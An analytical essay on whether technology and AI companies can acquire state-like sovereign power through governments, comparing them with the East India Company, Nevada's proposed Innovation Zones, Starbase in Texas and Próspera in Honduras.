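# Whether a Technology Company Can Gain State-Like Power Through Governments

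## The difference between economic power and sovereignty

Technology companies now do much work that people associate with governments. They carry military communications, host public agencies' records and decide who may address audiences larger than the populations of most countries. Some scholars describe them as rivals of the state. Reijer Passchier, a constitutional lawyer, argues in Leiden University's *Are Big Tech companies new pseudo-states?* (2026) that they function like states without democratic control. Bradford (2026), in *How technology is reshaping the world order*, notes that other writers call them "new governors" with novel forms of sovereignty.

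Descriptions like these conflate different kinds of power. A company has some power if it can persuade a minister to cut a tax, run a prison under contract or keep an army, as some companies once did. The question is whether a company can turn money and technology into the powers of a state. The most likely way is through governments, because they already hold those powers and can lend them, give them away or use them on a company's behalf. Answering the question requires a definition of sovereignty narrow enough to exclude some powerful organisations.

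### Sovereignty

Sovereignty is final authority to govern a territory and its people. Other states recognise that authority, and no higher authority can overrule it.

Many accounts of sovereignty start with force. In his 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, the German sociologist Max Weber defined the state as the community that successfully claims a "monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" in a given territory. Under this definition, other institutions and individuals may use force as far as the state permits. A shop's security guard, for example, can restrain a thief because the law allows it, and a legislature can change that law. Whether an armed company rivals the state therefore depends on whether the state could disarm it.

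The political scientist Stephen Krasner (2001), in *Rethinking the sovereign state model*, found that people use the word "sovereignty" in four ways:

- *Interdependence sovereignty* is a state's ability to control what crosses its borders, including goods, capital, people, ideas and diseases.
- *Domestic sovereignty* covers the structures of authority inside a state and how effectively they regulate behaviour.
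- *Vattelian sovereignty*, after the eighteenth-century Swiss jurist Emmerich de Vattel, is the exclusion of outside authority from a state's own affairs.
- *International legal sovereignty* is recognition by other states as a body that can make agreements with them.

A state can have some of Krasner's four kinds of sovereignty and lack others. Somalia in the late 1990s could not regulate its borders, though no foreign power was trying to run its institutions. The Soviet Union's satellites in eastern Europe had international recognition but very little autonomy. Krasner thinks there was never a golden age when states had all four, which counts against claims that technology companies have recently broken an intact system.

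For companies, the most important part of Krasner's analysis is the difference between authority and control. When international capital flows defeat a government's monetary policy, the government has lost control, but nobody disputes its right to set monetary policy, and nobody else has acquired that right. Similarly, a state's inability to stop something from happening online does not by itself make the company that owns the website sovereign there, although arguments about technology companies often assume that it does. The company would also have to acquire authority. Private parties have occasionally done so. Krasner's examples of outside authority include the bondholders' committees that regulated financial activity in some Balkan states in the nineteenth century.

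Lawyers disagree about how much recognition matters. Under the declaratory theory, an entity that governs a territory is a state whether or not other states recognise it, while under the constitutive theory, recognition makes it a state. The *Montevideo Convention on the Rights and Duties of States* (1933) is closer to the declaratory theory. Article 1 requires a state to have a permanent population, a defined territory, a government and the capacity to enter into relations with other states, and Article 3 makes its political existence independent of recognition. Krasner (2013) argued in *Recognition* that neither theory fits practice well. When he wrote, Somaliland governed itself without recognition from any other state, and Taiwan had a globalised economy and received American military aid although only about 20 members of the United Nations recognised it.

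A technology company has a weak claim to statehood under either theory. Its users are not a permanent population, since they live under other governments and can close their accounts. Any land it owns is subject to the laws of the country where it is located. It also lacks diplomatic recognition.

### Economic power

Economic power is the ability to get others to act by offering or withholding money, goods, jobs or services. In *Economy and Society* (1922), Weber defined power in general as the probability that someone can carry out their will despite resistance, whatever the basis for that probability. He used the term *Herrschaft* for the probability that a given group of people will obey a command with a given content. Economic power is power in Weber's general sense, but governing requires *Herrschaft*.

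In a town where one factory employs half the workers, the owner might threaten to close the plant unless the council lowers the property tax. The council may well give in, and the owner will have had more effect on the tax than any voter. But the owner cannot set the tax. If the council refuses, the owner can pay, leave, or sue in a court that the state runs. The council, or the legislature above it, can raise the tax, rezone the site or take the land with compensation, and can send police if the owner bars the gate. A government too poor or too frightened to do any of this would be weak, but the owner would still not have its authority.

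### Five powers and three grades

Most of the interesting cases lie between the factory owner and a state. One way to sort them is by how close a company comes to controlling five things that states normally decide: armed force, taxation, law and courts, territory, and dealings with other states. Control over these is *state-like power*, and there are three grades of it. A company has *influence* when it gets a government to act but the government still decides. It has *delegated power* when it exercises a power of government itself, but the government can take that power back. It has *independent power* when it keeps the power even if the government wants it back.

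| | Influence | Delegated power | Independent power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed force | A company persuades a government to send troops | A licensed contractor guards a military base | A company keeps its troops after an order to disband them |
| Taxation | A company wins an exemption | A company collects a tax under a public grant | A company goes on collecting after the grant ends |
| Law and courts | A legislature passes a bill that a company drafted | A company runs a tribunal whose rulings state courts enforce | A company enforces rulings that state courts have struck down |
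| Territory | A company obtains a zoning change | A company administers a zone on revocable terms | A company can shut the state's officials out of the zone |
| Dealings with other states | An embassy presses a company's case | A company signs treaties under a charter | A company keeps treaties that its home government disowns |

This grid is a working tool made for this comparison, and none of the works discussed here uses it. A power that no government has tried to withdraw is hard to grade, because only a conflict reveals whether the power is independent. The grade also depends on which government is considered. A company may hold a power only as long as its home state allows, yet exercise it over foreigners who cannot take it away, as the East India Company did. The grid also has no separate row for some of what technology companies do. Withholding a service is economic power by definition,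 but it can settle a military question, as when SpaceX's owner, Elon Musk, refused to extend Starlink satellite coverage for a Ukrainian attack.

### Company size and national output

Popular arguments that technology companies have state-like standing usually begin with their size. In June 2026 Steven Boykey Sidley, a columnist for Daily Maverick, put the combined valuation of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX at nearly $4 trillion and likened it to India's gross domestic product (GDP). Academic writers make the same comparison. Bosoer's *Between retreat and return* notes that the market value of a handful of companies exceeds the GDP of several countries and even regions. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) compares the valuations of Google, Amazon and OpenAI with the GDP of small states.

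A company's valuation is a stock, the price of owning it at one moment, whereas a country's GDP is a flow, its output over a year. Comparing the two is like comparing the price of a house with a neighbour's annual salary.

Comparing a company's valuation with a country's GDP exaggerates the company's economic size. Under a standard formula, if a company's profits grow at a steady rate *g* and investors require a return *r*, the company is worth next year's profit divided by (*r* − *g*). If, for illustration, the gap between *r* and *g* is 4 percentage points, a $4 trillion valuation corresponds to a yearly profit of $160 billion, while India produces about $4 trillion every year. The formula suits mature companies better than young, fast-growing ones that are losing money, because the valuations of young companies depend on profits that may arrive much later or never. GDP also includes everybody's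 wages, whereas a valuation covers only what shareholders expect to receive.

Comparing a company's revenue with government spending avoids the first problem, because both are flows. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November. At that rate, its annual revenue would be $68 billion, or about 1% of the roughly $7 trillion the US federal government spends each year. Federal spending is also a better yardstick here than GDP because the government directs that spending, while most of GDP belongs to households and firms.

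Anthropic is growing so quickly that a single quarter may understate where it is going. Its revenue was $1.4 billion in the same quarter a year earlier, and it grew by about 47% from the previous quarter to this one. Four more quarters of 47% growth would bring annualised revenue to about $318 billion, which would be extraordinary for a business but still only about 4.5% of current spending by the federal government that regulates it.

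Even revenue flatters a company when the comparison is with GDP. National statisticians build GDP from *value added*, which is what a producer sells minus what it buys from other producers. If a bakery sells bread for $100 and spends $60 on flour and electricity, it adds $40. Adding up revenues would count the flour twice, once at the mill and again in the loaf. An AI company buys a great deal of computing from other firms, and that part of its revenue is their output. Revenue is therefore a ceiling on the value added in its sales. From the income side, value added is roughly wages plus depreciation plus operating profit. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter, so on its own books it added less than its wage bill and depreciation combined. (Statisticians also count software that a firm builds for its own use as output, which raises the figure for a developer of AI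 models, though nowhere near enough to close a gap of this size.)

The largest companies also lose their rank more often than the largest countries do. In an essay for *Oligarchic sovereignty* (2025), a forum by Atal, Taggart and colleagues, Daniel Drezner found that none of the ten largest corporations by market value in 1980 was still in the top ten in 2025, and only one from 2000 was. Of the ten largest countries by GDP, eight from 1980 and all ten from 2000 were still in the top ten.

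None of these numbers would measure sovereignty even if economists agreed on all of them. The Daily Maverick column is about how much of the companies the American state should take. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a one-time tax of 50%, payable in stock, with voting rights and board seats for a public fund, and President Trump had floated government stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Even if neither idea is adopted, a legislature could in principle impose either one on a company of any size, whereas nobody has the authority to take a half share of a sovereign state such as India.

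### Are technology companies already sovereign?

The best-known argument that technology companies hold sovereignty comes from the political scientist Ian Bremmer, in *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?* (2021). He argued that the largest ones hold it over cyberspace, where states have limited power, and that this makes them geopolitical actors in their own right. His main evidence was the aftermath of the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. Without any government order, Facebook and Twitter removed President Trump, payment companies cut him off, and Amazon, Apple and Google dropped Parler, a social network that rioters had used. He added that Microsoft, rather than either of the American agencies one might have expected, was the first to discover and cut off the Russian hackers who had breached US government networks. *Technopolarity* (2023), a report by his consultancy,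 Eurasia Group, gave the theory its name and defined it as an order in which sovereignty rests on data, algorithms and servers instead of territory and military might.

That definition excludes two of the five powers, force and territory. The claim is not much stronger on taxation, because a seller owes an app store's commission only for using the store, though it may feel like a tax. The claim is strongest on law and courts. A platform writes rules, judges breaches and punishes by exclusion, which can hurt somebody who earns a living there more than a fine would. Still, property owners may ordinarily exclude people, within limits that the state sets. Singh and Reuel describe how the European Union tightened those limits in its Digital Services Act of 2022. The largest platforms must explain their moderation decisions and let users challenge them in out-of-court settlements, and they face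 fines of up to 6% of annual turnover. In the same year, Russia banned Facebook and Instagram.

Denmark appointed an ambassador to the technology industry in 2017, and the EU's diplomatic service opened an office in Silicon Valley in 2022. Bosoer cites both as signs of the companies' standing, and Bremmer's side can point to them as evidence of diplomatic dealings with states. They show that governments want something from the companies, but sending an envoy to lobby Google does not amount to recognising it as a state. Bosoer concludes that the state shows no clear signs of retreat, and that dependence on the companies is driving governments to demand more digital sovereignty.

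Corporations exist because state law creates them, and their servers, money and staff are in places that states control. Bremmer conceded much of this in 2021, calling technology companies' takeover of state roles "to some extent a policy choice". If so, the companies hold at most delegated power, and the dispute is over how hard it would be for governments to choose differently.

Susana Coroado took a more cautious view in a working paper published by re:constitution (2023), a European fellowship programme on democracy and the rule of law. In the passages that Singh and Reuel quote, she does not expect big technology companies to eventually replace states, because their economic power is not necessarily intended or able to replace political power. But she thinks their wealth may enable them to "capture, subdue or, at times, ignore political power". In terms of the grid, capturing and subduing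 a government are strong forms of influence, since the government still issues the orders. Ignoring it is more serious, because a company that breaks a law without consequences and keeps operating has escaped the state's control in that matter. It has independent power only if it is also exercising a power of government and the state has tried and failed to stop it. Passchier gives examples similar to Coroado's in Leiden University's article. They are influencing legislation, putting pressure on governments and avoiding taxes, which is far short of being able to levy them.

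Bremmer had earlier sketched futures in which either companies or states prevailed, but by 2025 he too had moved towards the idea of capture. His *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question* describes a fusion of corporate and state power in the United States and firm state control in China. Founders who had once wanted to escape government now sought to take it over, partly because AI and other frontier technologies cannot grow without state support. Musk spent nearly $300 million on helping Trump regain the presidency in 2024, then received sweeping authority over federal agencies while keeping control of his companies.

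This argument is much stronger than the one from 2021 because it concerns real powers of government, such as dismissing civil servants and opening their files. But a president lent those powers to Musk personally, and SpaceX and Tesla held no office. As Erin Lockwood recounts in *Oligarchic sovereignty*, Musk was a "special government employee" with a term of 130 days, and he left in May 2025. Borrowed authority can still do lasting harm in a few months, and public institutions could come to serve a narrow elite, as Bremmer fears, without anyone becoming independent of the state. Csernatoni (2025) reaches a similar position from Europe in *Corporate Geopolitics*. She sees a hybrid form of sovereignty in which states still legislate but often govern through corporate intermediaries. That description is accurate, but it doesn't specify whether the state or the company can overrule the other.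 In her example of China's crackdown on the technology company Alibaba, the state clearly could.

Maha Rafi Atal's introduction to *Oligarchic sovereignty* makes the most literal claim about sovereignty, that some technology billionaires want territory to rule. She tests this on cases that touch several of the five powers. In 2021 the governor of Nevada proposed "Innovation Zones" for technology companies that bought at least 78 square miles of land and invested $1 billion. Such a company could have imposed taxes and set up courts and school districts. That would have given it three of the five powers, all of them delegated, but the governor dropped the plan after an outcry. Under Musk's plan for Starbase, a company town around SpaceX's site in Texas, the town would appoint its own environmental regulators, but a Texas town has only the powers that Texas gives it. Atal also writes that Amazon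 collects its own taxes in newly chartered towns around its warehouses, which would also be a power held under a public charter. Facebook partly funds the police in Menlo Park, California, and Atal says this gives the company a say in policing decisions, which is influence over a public force.

The overseas cases are weaker. Praxis, a venture backed by investors including Peter Thiel, has tried since 2019 to buy and govern Greenland, and its founder reported that the Greenlanders "do not want to be bought". The entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan, who coined the term "network-state" for such communities, includes diplomatic recognition in his definition, but Atal gives no instance of a state granting it. She calls the billionaires "aspirant sovereigns", and the evidence supports the word "aspirant". She also makes a strong claim about their influence. Colonial companies had armies, she argues,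 whereas today's billionaires use the state to turn their property into territory, for instance by encouraging the Trump administration to acquire Greenland.

Jack Taggart and Seth Schindler answer her in the same forum. In Atal's paraphrase, they show that the state often conscripts technology companies into national security projects. Their own argument concerns the transnational capitalist class, which scholars of globalisation described for decades as having interests above those of any one country. Taggart and Schindler think that rivalry between the United States and China has undone much of that. Intel embraced the subsidies of the 2022 CHIPS Act and their terms. Apple tried to stay neutral by moving some production from China to India and Vietnam, and the Trump administration reprimanded it for not moving production to America. Microsoft promised to shield its European operations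 from Washington, but they doubt that it can. They conclude that technology billionaires are "anything but independent from the US state".

The evidence supports Taggart and Schindler's view of companies' independent power, at least for American companies facing their own government. It is less conclusive about influence than their term "conscription" suggests, because a state that needs a company has reasons to please it. Bradford says governments are reluctant to rein in these companies because they depend on them for economic growth and national security. Taggart and Schindler themselves describe Musk's role in government as a coupling of private wealth with the machinery of the state, which is hard to call conscription.

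Singh and Reuel try to get past the question of who is winning. They define power as the ability to influence, constrain or enable the other side, and sort dealings between states and AI companies into four types, each with a case:

- A company's action weakens a state. Russian operatives used Meta's platforms to interfere in the US election of 2016.
- A state's action weakens companies. The EU imposed its digital and AI laws.
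- A company's action strengthens a state. The Chinese developer DeepSeek censors its models' answers in line with government policy, and Chinese surveillance systems incorporate its technology.
- A state's action strengthens companies. The second Trump administration removed AI rules and backed Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and its partners to invest up to $500 billion in American data centres.

The framework rightly allows both sides to gain at once. But it tracks who benefits, not who has the final say, so it cannot show by itself whether any company is sovereign. Meta exercised none of the five powers in 2016; one state used its platform against another. DeepSeek serves a government that gives it orders. Singh and Reuel acknowledge that they have no measure of how much power is transferred, and that they often cannot tell whether a company meant to weaken a state or only owned a tool that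 someone else used.

Stargate shows why the difference matters. Singh and Reuel treat it as a case of the state strengthening companies, while Taggart and Schindler treat it as private infrastructure serving American strategy, since it was also meant to offer allied countries access to American AI and chips. Both readings fit the facts because the government and the companies both expected to gain. To judge how much power the companies have, one would need to know what would happen if Washington wanted the project stopped, which can't be learned from an announcement at the White House. When a government grants power through a written charter, lease or contract, the terms at least specify who may end the grant and how.

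## Powers of government granted to companies

A government grants governing powers to a company in exchange for something it cannot provide or would rather not pay for, such as investment, revenue or a presence in places its officials cannot easily reach. It uses a charter, statute or contract to let the company do some of what states normally do, usually within limits and sometimes for a fixed term. The company then writes the rules, hires the guards and collects the money. If the government changes its mind, it can repeal the law, decline to renew the charter, buy the company out or ask a court to annul the grant.

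A government that delegates powers to a company keeps the legal right to revoke them, but doing so usually gets harder the longer the company holds them. After twenty years, the company may employ the only trained administrators and the only soldiers in the area, and the government may depend on its payments. A grant can also make revocation more expensive by promising the company compensation in advance.

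### The East India Company

Elizabeth I chartered the East India Company in 1600. A voyage to Asia took about five months each way, and a company could seek trade there, and fight for it if necessary, at no expense to the Crown. The political scientist Swati Srivastava (2022) traced how the Company's powers grew in *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty*, using the records of 16,740 meetings of its directors and shareholders. The first charter let the Company make laws that did not conflict with England's, punish offenders, and wage war using the Crown's ships. From 1661 it could raise its own forces and make peace with non-Christian rulers. The Crown gave it Bombay in 1669, with "absolute Dominion, and Sovereignty" over the port and island, and from 1677 it could mint money. Srivastava explains in an appendix that shareholders elected the Company's 24 directors.

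Historians use the term *company-state* for a chartered company that also governed. Philip Stern's *The Company-State* (2011) argues that the East India Company was a government of sorts long before it conquered much territory, and the letters that Srivastava quotes support this. In 1689 the directors told their council in Bombay that revenue mattered as much as trade, because it "must make us a nation in India". Besides its English charter, the Company held trading grants from the Mughal emperor, and a company with grants from two states can use each against the other. The directors told their staff to take the Mughal grants in the name of the Company rather than of the English nation, so that only the Company would have jurisdiction under them.

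English judges treated the East India Company's authority as coming from the king. When the Company sued Thomas Sandys in the 1680s for planning a voyage to Asia without its licence, the court upheld its monopoly because the king had the power to control trade, as he did war and peace.

The Company got its revenue in Bengal. In 1756 the nawab (ruler) of Bengal, Siraj ud-Daulah, attacked the Company's fort at Calcutta. Robert Clive retook the city and defeated the nawab at Plassey in June 1757, and the Company then kept a compliant nawab on the throne while it ran Bengal itself. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the *diwani*, the right to collect Bengal's taxes. According to Srivastava, it could now tax 10 million people, about twice England's population. Four years later Clive told Parliament that the Company received between five and six million pounds a year and had an army of fifty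 thousand men.

The right to collect taxes made the Company much more dangerous, because it could now finance its own expansion. Earlier wars had been over ports and trading rights. After 1765, taxes paid for soldiers, the soldiers took territory, and the territory yielded more taxes. In a 2026 Bloomberg column comparing AI companies with the Company, Gautam Mukunda writes that the Company's army eventually grew to about 260,000 soldiers, roughly twice the size of Britain's own, and that they swore allegiance to the Company instead of the Crown.

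Mukunda also writes that the Company raised taxes during the famine of 1769–70, which killed at least a million people and perhaps as many as 10 million. These numbers are very rough, since 10 million deaths is inconsistent with a taxable population of 10 million, and Clive spoke of 20 million subjects. None of the people who could vote in the Company or in Parliament were starving, and the taxpayers had no vote in either.

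Britain first responded to the tax grant by asking for a share. In 1767 the Company's directors argued that the public had no claim on territorial revenue. Parliament opened an inquiry, and the Company agreed to pay £400,000 a year (about £46 million today), but the agreement did not settle who owned Bengal. Within three years the Company could not keep up the payments, because corruption and wars had drained its finances and Dutch smugglers had taken its tea trade in America.

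In 1772 the prime minister, Lord North, offered a £1.5 million rescue on condition that the Company accept a governor-general for India. The directors said they would rather refuse the money. Parliament resolved in 1773 that the Company's territory, treaties and "military and civil powers" belonged to the state, but North chose not to press the claim. According to the historian Nick Robins, whom Srivastava quotes, North saw the Company's monopoly as the main way of bringing Indian wealth to Britain. The Act of 1773 did establish a governor-general, and the first was Warren Hastings, who had already governed Calcutta for the Company.

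Pitt's India Act of 1784 set up six commissioners to supervise the Company's rule, gave the British government ultimate authority and forbade wars of conquest. The Company nevertheless fought Mysore twice more before 1800. It stopped trading in 1833 and from then on only administered territory. After the Indian uprising of 1857 the British state took over its lands and army, and in 1858 began to rule India directly.

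### Why control took a century

Direct rule came 101 years after Plassey, although Parliament had the legal authority to impose it all along. Distance was part of the reason. A letter to India and its reply took ten months, long enough to start and end a war, so officials in Calcutta made the decisions. In June 1782 Parliament called on the directors to remove Hastings for unlawfully imprisoning the raja of Benares. The directors agreed in August but had changed their minds by October, because Hastings was gaining ground in a war against the Marathas, a rival Indian power, and they thought it a bad time to lose him.

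The government also knew very little. After the Act of 1784 the directors set out to cut superfluous posts in India, but found it "difficult and in many cases impossible" to learn what the posts were really worth. They left the first draft of the cuts to the officials in India. Ministers relied on the directors, so they were even less able to audit the company's staff.

Many members of Parliament also had a financial stake in the Company they were being asked to regulate. Mukunda says that in the 1770s almost a quarter of the House of Commons owned Company shares or received payments from it. When the House of Lords acquitted Hastings in 1795 after a seven-year trial, his chief accuser, Edmund Burke, was not surprised, because the Company had friends in Parliament. The Company was also not a pressing danger to people in Britain. In the early 1800s Parliament observed that such a rich body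 would threaten the stability of the state if its wealth were not so far away.

Scholars disagree about what eventually made Britain act against the Company. *Outsourcing Empire* (2020), by Andrew Phillips and Jason Sharman, describes an international system that once tolerated shared sovereignty but gradually reserved the powers of government for states. The usual explanation of the Company's part in this is that it governed so badly and so expensively that ministers had to step in. Srivastava thinks that the Company's own claims mattered too. After the Company gained control of Bengal, she argues, its directors began to treat their authority as a right rather than a privilege lent by the Crown, which Parliament could not tolerate.

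As evidence, she counts how often sovereign rights came up at directors' meetings between 1750 and 1775. The count rises sharply around peace agreements and the tax grant, and peaks with the Act of 1773. She also notes that the directors defended their "rights, privileges, and inheritances" in 1698 but spoke only of rights in 1772.

Neither is conclusive. Directors would naturally discuss their powers most when Parliament was threatening to remove those powers. The word "privileges" also reappears in a 1783 petition that Srivastava quotes, and by asking Parliament for "the benefit of the Law of the Land", the Company accepted that Parliament makes the law. Hastings is a stronger example, because he maintained that the Company's rights over Benares came from Mughal custom and not from any British statute. Still, Parliament imposed its first serious conditions in the year the Company ran out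 of money, and the Company's need for a rescue probably explains the timing better than anything the directors said about sovereignty.

The Company's powers were therefore delegated in relation to Britain, although the reversal over Hastings in 1782 came close to independence. They were independent in relation to Bengal, because neither the nawab nor the Mughal emperor could take back the right to collect taxes. Srivastava later used the term *hybrid sovereignty* for arrangements in which public and private bodies exercise sovereign power together. The term suits the Company well, but one still has to ask which partner could dismiss the other.

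### Nevada and Starbase

Modern grants are much smaller. In 2021, Nevada's governor, Steve Sisolak, proposed and then abandoned Innovation Zones, an idea that Atal and colleagues attribute to Jeffrey Berns, a cryptocurrency millionaire. Sisolak wanted to restart the state's economy and described the zones as an "alternative form of local government". A company that met the land and investment thresholds would have governed an area larger than Washington, D.C., with its own taxes and courts. The state legislature could legally have repealed the grant, but repeal would have been much harder once thousands of people had moved in and the company had become the region's main employer. Opponents stopped the plan before then, when there was almost nothing to undo.

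SpaceX instead used an ordinary procedure in Texas law that lets the residents of an area vote to become a city. In December 2024 the company wrote to Cameron County asking for such a vote around its launch site, citing the billions it was investing and the revenue it was creating for local businesses and government, according to tportal's *Musk priprema novi grandiozan projekt*. Residents approved the change in May 2025 by 212 votes to 6. Infostart's *Már saját városa is van Elon Musknak* (2025) notes that most of the 283 eligible voters worked for SpaceX. The new city, Starbase, acquired powers over planning and taxation.

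The first mayor of Starbase, Texas, Bobby Peden, was SpaceX's vice-president for testing and launch. According to Trend's *Elon Musk bude mať vlastné mikromestečko. Dopriali mu ho zamestnanci SpaceX*, control of zoning and building permits passed from the county to the city's commission, whose members were all current or former SpaceX employees. The city later gained the power to close Boca Chica Beach for launches, a power the county had held since 2013. Islands' *Texas' Remote Town Is One Of America's Newest Cities* puts the population at about 500, nearly all of them employees and their families, and says that nobody can move there without a company ID.

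The city formally holds these powers, not SpaceX, and its residents can vote the commissioners out. In practice, a resident who did so might be voting against a manager at work, and the company owns most of the houses in town. A charter delegates power to a company directly, whereas Texas delegated it to the city's residents, most of whom SpaceX chooses.

The city is trying to grow. In August, *Elon Musk's Starbase wants to expand in south Texas* (Leaños, 2026) reported on a proposal to annex about 7,100 acres, more than seven times the city's original area. The mayor and one of the two commissioners worked for SpaceX at the time. Landowners and activists objected, partly because the city would control road access. In November, *Starbase says Boca Chica beach not part of potential land deal* (Garcia, 2026) reported that Texas and SpaceX were considering a land deal, and that the city said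 the beach was not part of it.

Texas can still take back whatever it has given. The legislature could pass a law returning control of the beach to the county or narrowing the city's powers, and SpaceX would have little basis for claiming compensation. But the state is unlikely to be considering this, because it wants the rockets and is discussing giving SpaceX more land.

### Próspera

Próspera, on the Honduran island of Roatán, is the most ambitious of the modern grants and the only one a government has tried to cancel. Its developer, Honduras Próspera Inc., is an American property company with technology investors, including Peter Thiel. In 2013, to attract jobs and foreign capital, Honduras amended its constitution and passed a law allowing semi-autonomous zones called ZEDEs (from the Spanish for "employment and economic development zones"), which could set their own policies and regulations.

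Honduras Próspera Inc.'s *Claimants' Memorial* (2025), filed in its case against Honduras, describes a business that would sell and develop land and provide "governance-as-a-service" to residents for a fee.

The Republic of Honduras (2024) told the same tribunal that this amounted to a "micro-state". It said that Próspera writes nearly all the law in the zone, runs a private court, decides what counts as money, keeps out Honduran police and officials, and has a security force that "operates as a paramilitary group". Honduras is a party to the case, and the company answers that a ZEDE is a political subdivision of Honduras and leaves its sovereignty intact. But some of the list comes from Próspera's own websites, which say that its arbitration centre hears contract disputes by default and that a committee set up by the zone's council oversees a police department.

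The important part of the grant is the promise about how it could end. The company's argument has several steps:

- The zone law said that investors would keep their rights for at least ten years after any repeal.
- Honduras then signed an investment treaty with Kuwait that guaranteed the zones' legal framework for 50 years.
- The zone law also had a *most-favoured-nation* clause, which promises an investor any better treatment that the country gives to others. So did Honduras's trade agreement with the United States.
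- An American company in a ZEDE was therefore entitled to 50 years as well.

If this is right, one Honduran government bound later governments for half a century, partly through a treaty with a country that had no obvious connection to Roatán.

Honduras replies that the grant was never valid. Its Supreme Court struck down an earlier version of the zones in 2012. Congress then dismissed the four judges responsible and passed a new law, which the reconstituted court approved. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights condemned the dismissals in 2023. Honduras adds that a committee of private-sector members and foreign investors, not Congress, approved Próspera. Two presidents whom Honduras accuses of corruption in its filing had picked the committee's members.

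President Xiomara Castro took office in 2022, and Congress repealed the zone law that April. The constitutional provisions survived until September 2024, when the Supreme Court held that the whole framework had been void from the start. The company says that Castro's government had packed this court, too. El Heraldo's *La PGR espera que Próspera busque conciliación con el Estado de Honduras* reports that the judges agreed unanimously that the zones were unconstitutional but voted only 8 to 7 to apply the ruling retroactively. The close split suggests that the judges were not simply following orders, which makes their agreement on the main question more persuasive. It also shows how contestable the decision on retroactivity was, the part of the ruling that matters most to an investor who had already built.

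#### The investor-state claim

Honduras Próspera Inc. had by then taken its case abroad. Many trade and investment treaties let a foreign investor bring a claim against the host state before a panel of arbitrators, without going through that state's courts. The usual venue is the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), a World Bank body. ICSID's member states must enforce its awards of money as if their own courts had made them. If a state loses and refuses to pay, the investor can therefore pursue that state's commercial assets in other countries.

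The company announced a claim of $10.7 billion in December 2022. Progressive International, which campaigns against the claim, calculated that this was two-thirds of Honduras's planned budget for 2023. It was also about 64 times the $166 million that the company says it raised. The claim was so large because the company wanted what its business plan would have been worth if it had succeeded, which its consultants put at $10.6 billion on average. *US Property Developer Now Seeking $1.6B From Honduras* (Simson, 2026) reported that by January 2026 the company had cut its demand to about $1.6 billion and was saying that it would prefer both sides "to put aside their differences". The reduced demand is still nearly ten times what the company says it raised.

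Honduras has lost the procedural rulings so far. The tribunal rejected its argument that investors had to try the Honduran courts first, according to Law360's *ICSID Tribunal Rejects Honduras’ Objection To Island City Investors’ $10B Claim* (2025). Law360's *Honduras’ Bid To Bifurcate $1.6B Island City Arbitration Denied By Tribunal* (2026) reports that a year later the tribunal refused to hear the country's remaining objections separately from the merits. Castro withdrew Honduras from ICSID in August 2024, but pending cases continued. Her successor, Nasry Asfura, returned Honduras to ICSID in August 2026 to reassure investors. El Heraldo's *Honduras regresa al Ciadi el 16 de agosto* (2026) quotes an arbitration specialist who expects a decision in the Próspera case in 2028.

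#### Who governs Próspera now

Próspera has continued to operate in the meantime, and on September 15, 2026 it swore in a "civil prosecutor", Alberto Hernández Franks. Próspera says his job includes enforcing the zone's rules, compelling payment of its taxes and supervising compliance with its rules on public order, according to Infobae's *Próspera ZEDE juramenta nuevo fiscal civil en medio de la disputa jurídica* (2026). Six days later the Honduran attorney general's office filed a criminal complaint accusing Hernández Franks and Jorge Colindres, the official who had sworn him in, of treason and usurping public functions (El Heraldo, *PGR acusa a dos figuras de ZEDE Próspera por traición*).

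The company said it was not a party to the complaint and proposed talks. The company would bring in more than $1 billion of investment if Honduras agreed to let it operate, according to El Heraldo's *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR* (2026). In October the attorney general said he was willing to listen but had to enforce the court's ruling.

Próspera fits the definition of independent power better than anything else American investors have built recently, because it has gone on exercising powers of government for two years after Honduras's highest court annulled them. But Honduras has not really tried to stop it. In its own filing, the company complains of harassment but concedes that the state "stops short" of making it shut down. Próspera is a resort development with a small police department, and it could not hold out against the Honduran army.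 It is protected by the damages Honduras might have to pay and by a new president who wants investors to come back. A settlement could still turn the arrangement back into delegated power, on terms that Honduras accepts.

| | East India Company, about 1770 | Nevada zones (proposed) | Starbase | Próspera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armed force | Its own army | None beyond local policing | None beyond a city's powers | Police department and private security |
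| Taxation | Collected Bengal's taxes | Could have taxed residents | City taxes | Collects its own taxes |
| Law and courts | Made laws and ran courts | Local courts | Zoning, permits and city rules | Own regulations and arbitration centre |
| Territory | Bombay and Bengal | At least 78 square miles | A small city, with power to close a beach | Land on Roatán and at La Ceiba |
| Dealings with other states | Treaties, war and peace | None | None | None, but its developer can sue Honduras under a treaty |
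| Who can revoke | Parliament; in Bengal, nobody | Nevada's legislature | Texas's legislature | Honduras, which has done so in law and may have to pay |

### How far the comparison with AI companies holds

Mukunda concedes that no AI company has a quarter of a million soldiers, though he wonders whether drones have made an army that size unnecessary. His comparison is more useful for understanding why governments can be slow to assert control than for predicting corporate empires.

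The East India Company's distance from London has only a partial parallel today, since a court order reaches San Francisco in seconds and the people it names can be in front of a judge the next day. The ignorance that distance caused is a closer parallel. Officials who want to know what an unreleased AI model can do depend heavily on the developer's own tests and staff, much as ministers depended on the Company's books. Officials today can fix this more easily than Lord North could, because a legislature can order audits and an independent evaluator can test the model directly, whereas nobody in London could inspect Bengal.

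The US government's reliance on AI companies only loosely resembles Britain's need for revenue. It could manage without the tax these companies pay, but it expects economic growth and military advantage from them, which it cannot easily get elsewhere. Large public stakes in AI companies, which both Senator Sanders and President Trump have suggested, would more closely resemble the shareholdings in Parliament. They would give the government votes in the boardroom, but also the kind of interest in the share price that made Parliament so patient with the Company. The rescue of 1772 suggests that a government has the most bargaining power when a company needs its money. An AI company that spends far ahead of its income may one day need public money, and the government could then set conditions that it would struggle to impose when the company was doing well.

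The conditions that made the East India Company a state in India do not apply to AI companies. It had a captive population to tax and an army to enforce collection, whereas an AI company depends on customers and investors who can leave. It also expanded while the Mughal Empire was breaking up. Phillips and Sharman's *Company-states and the creation of the global international system* argues that company-states succeeded in an era of weak sovereign states. American AI companies are headquartered in the best-armed state in the world, which already gives them orders.

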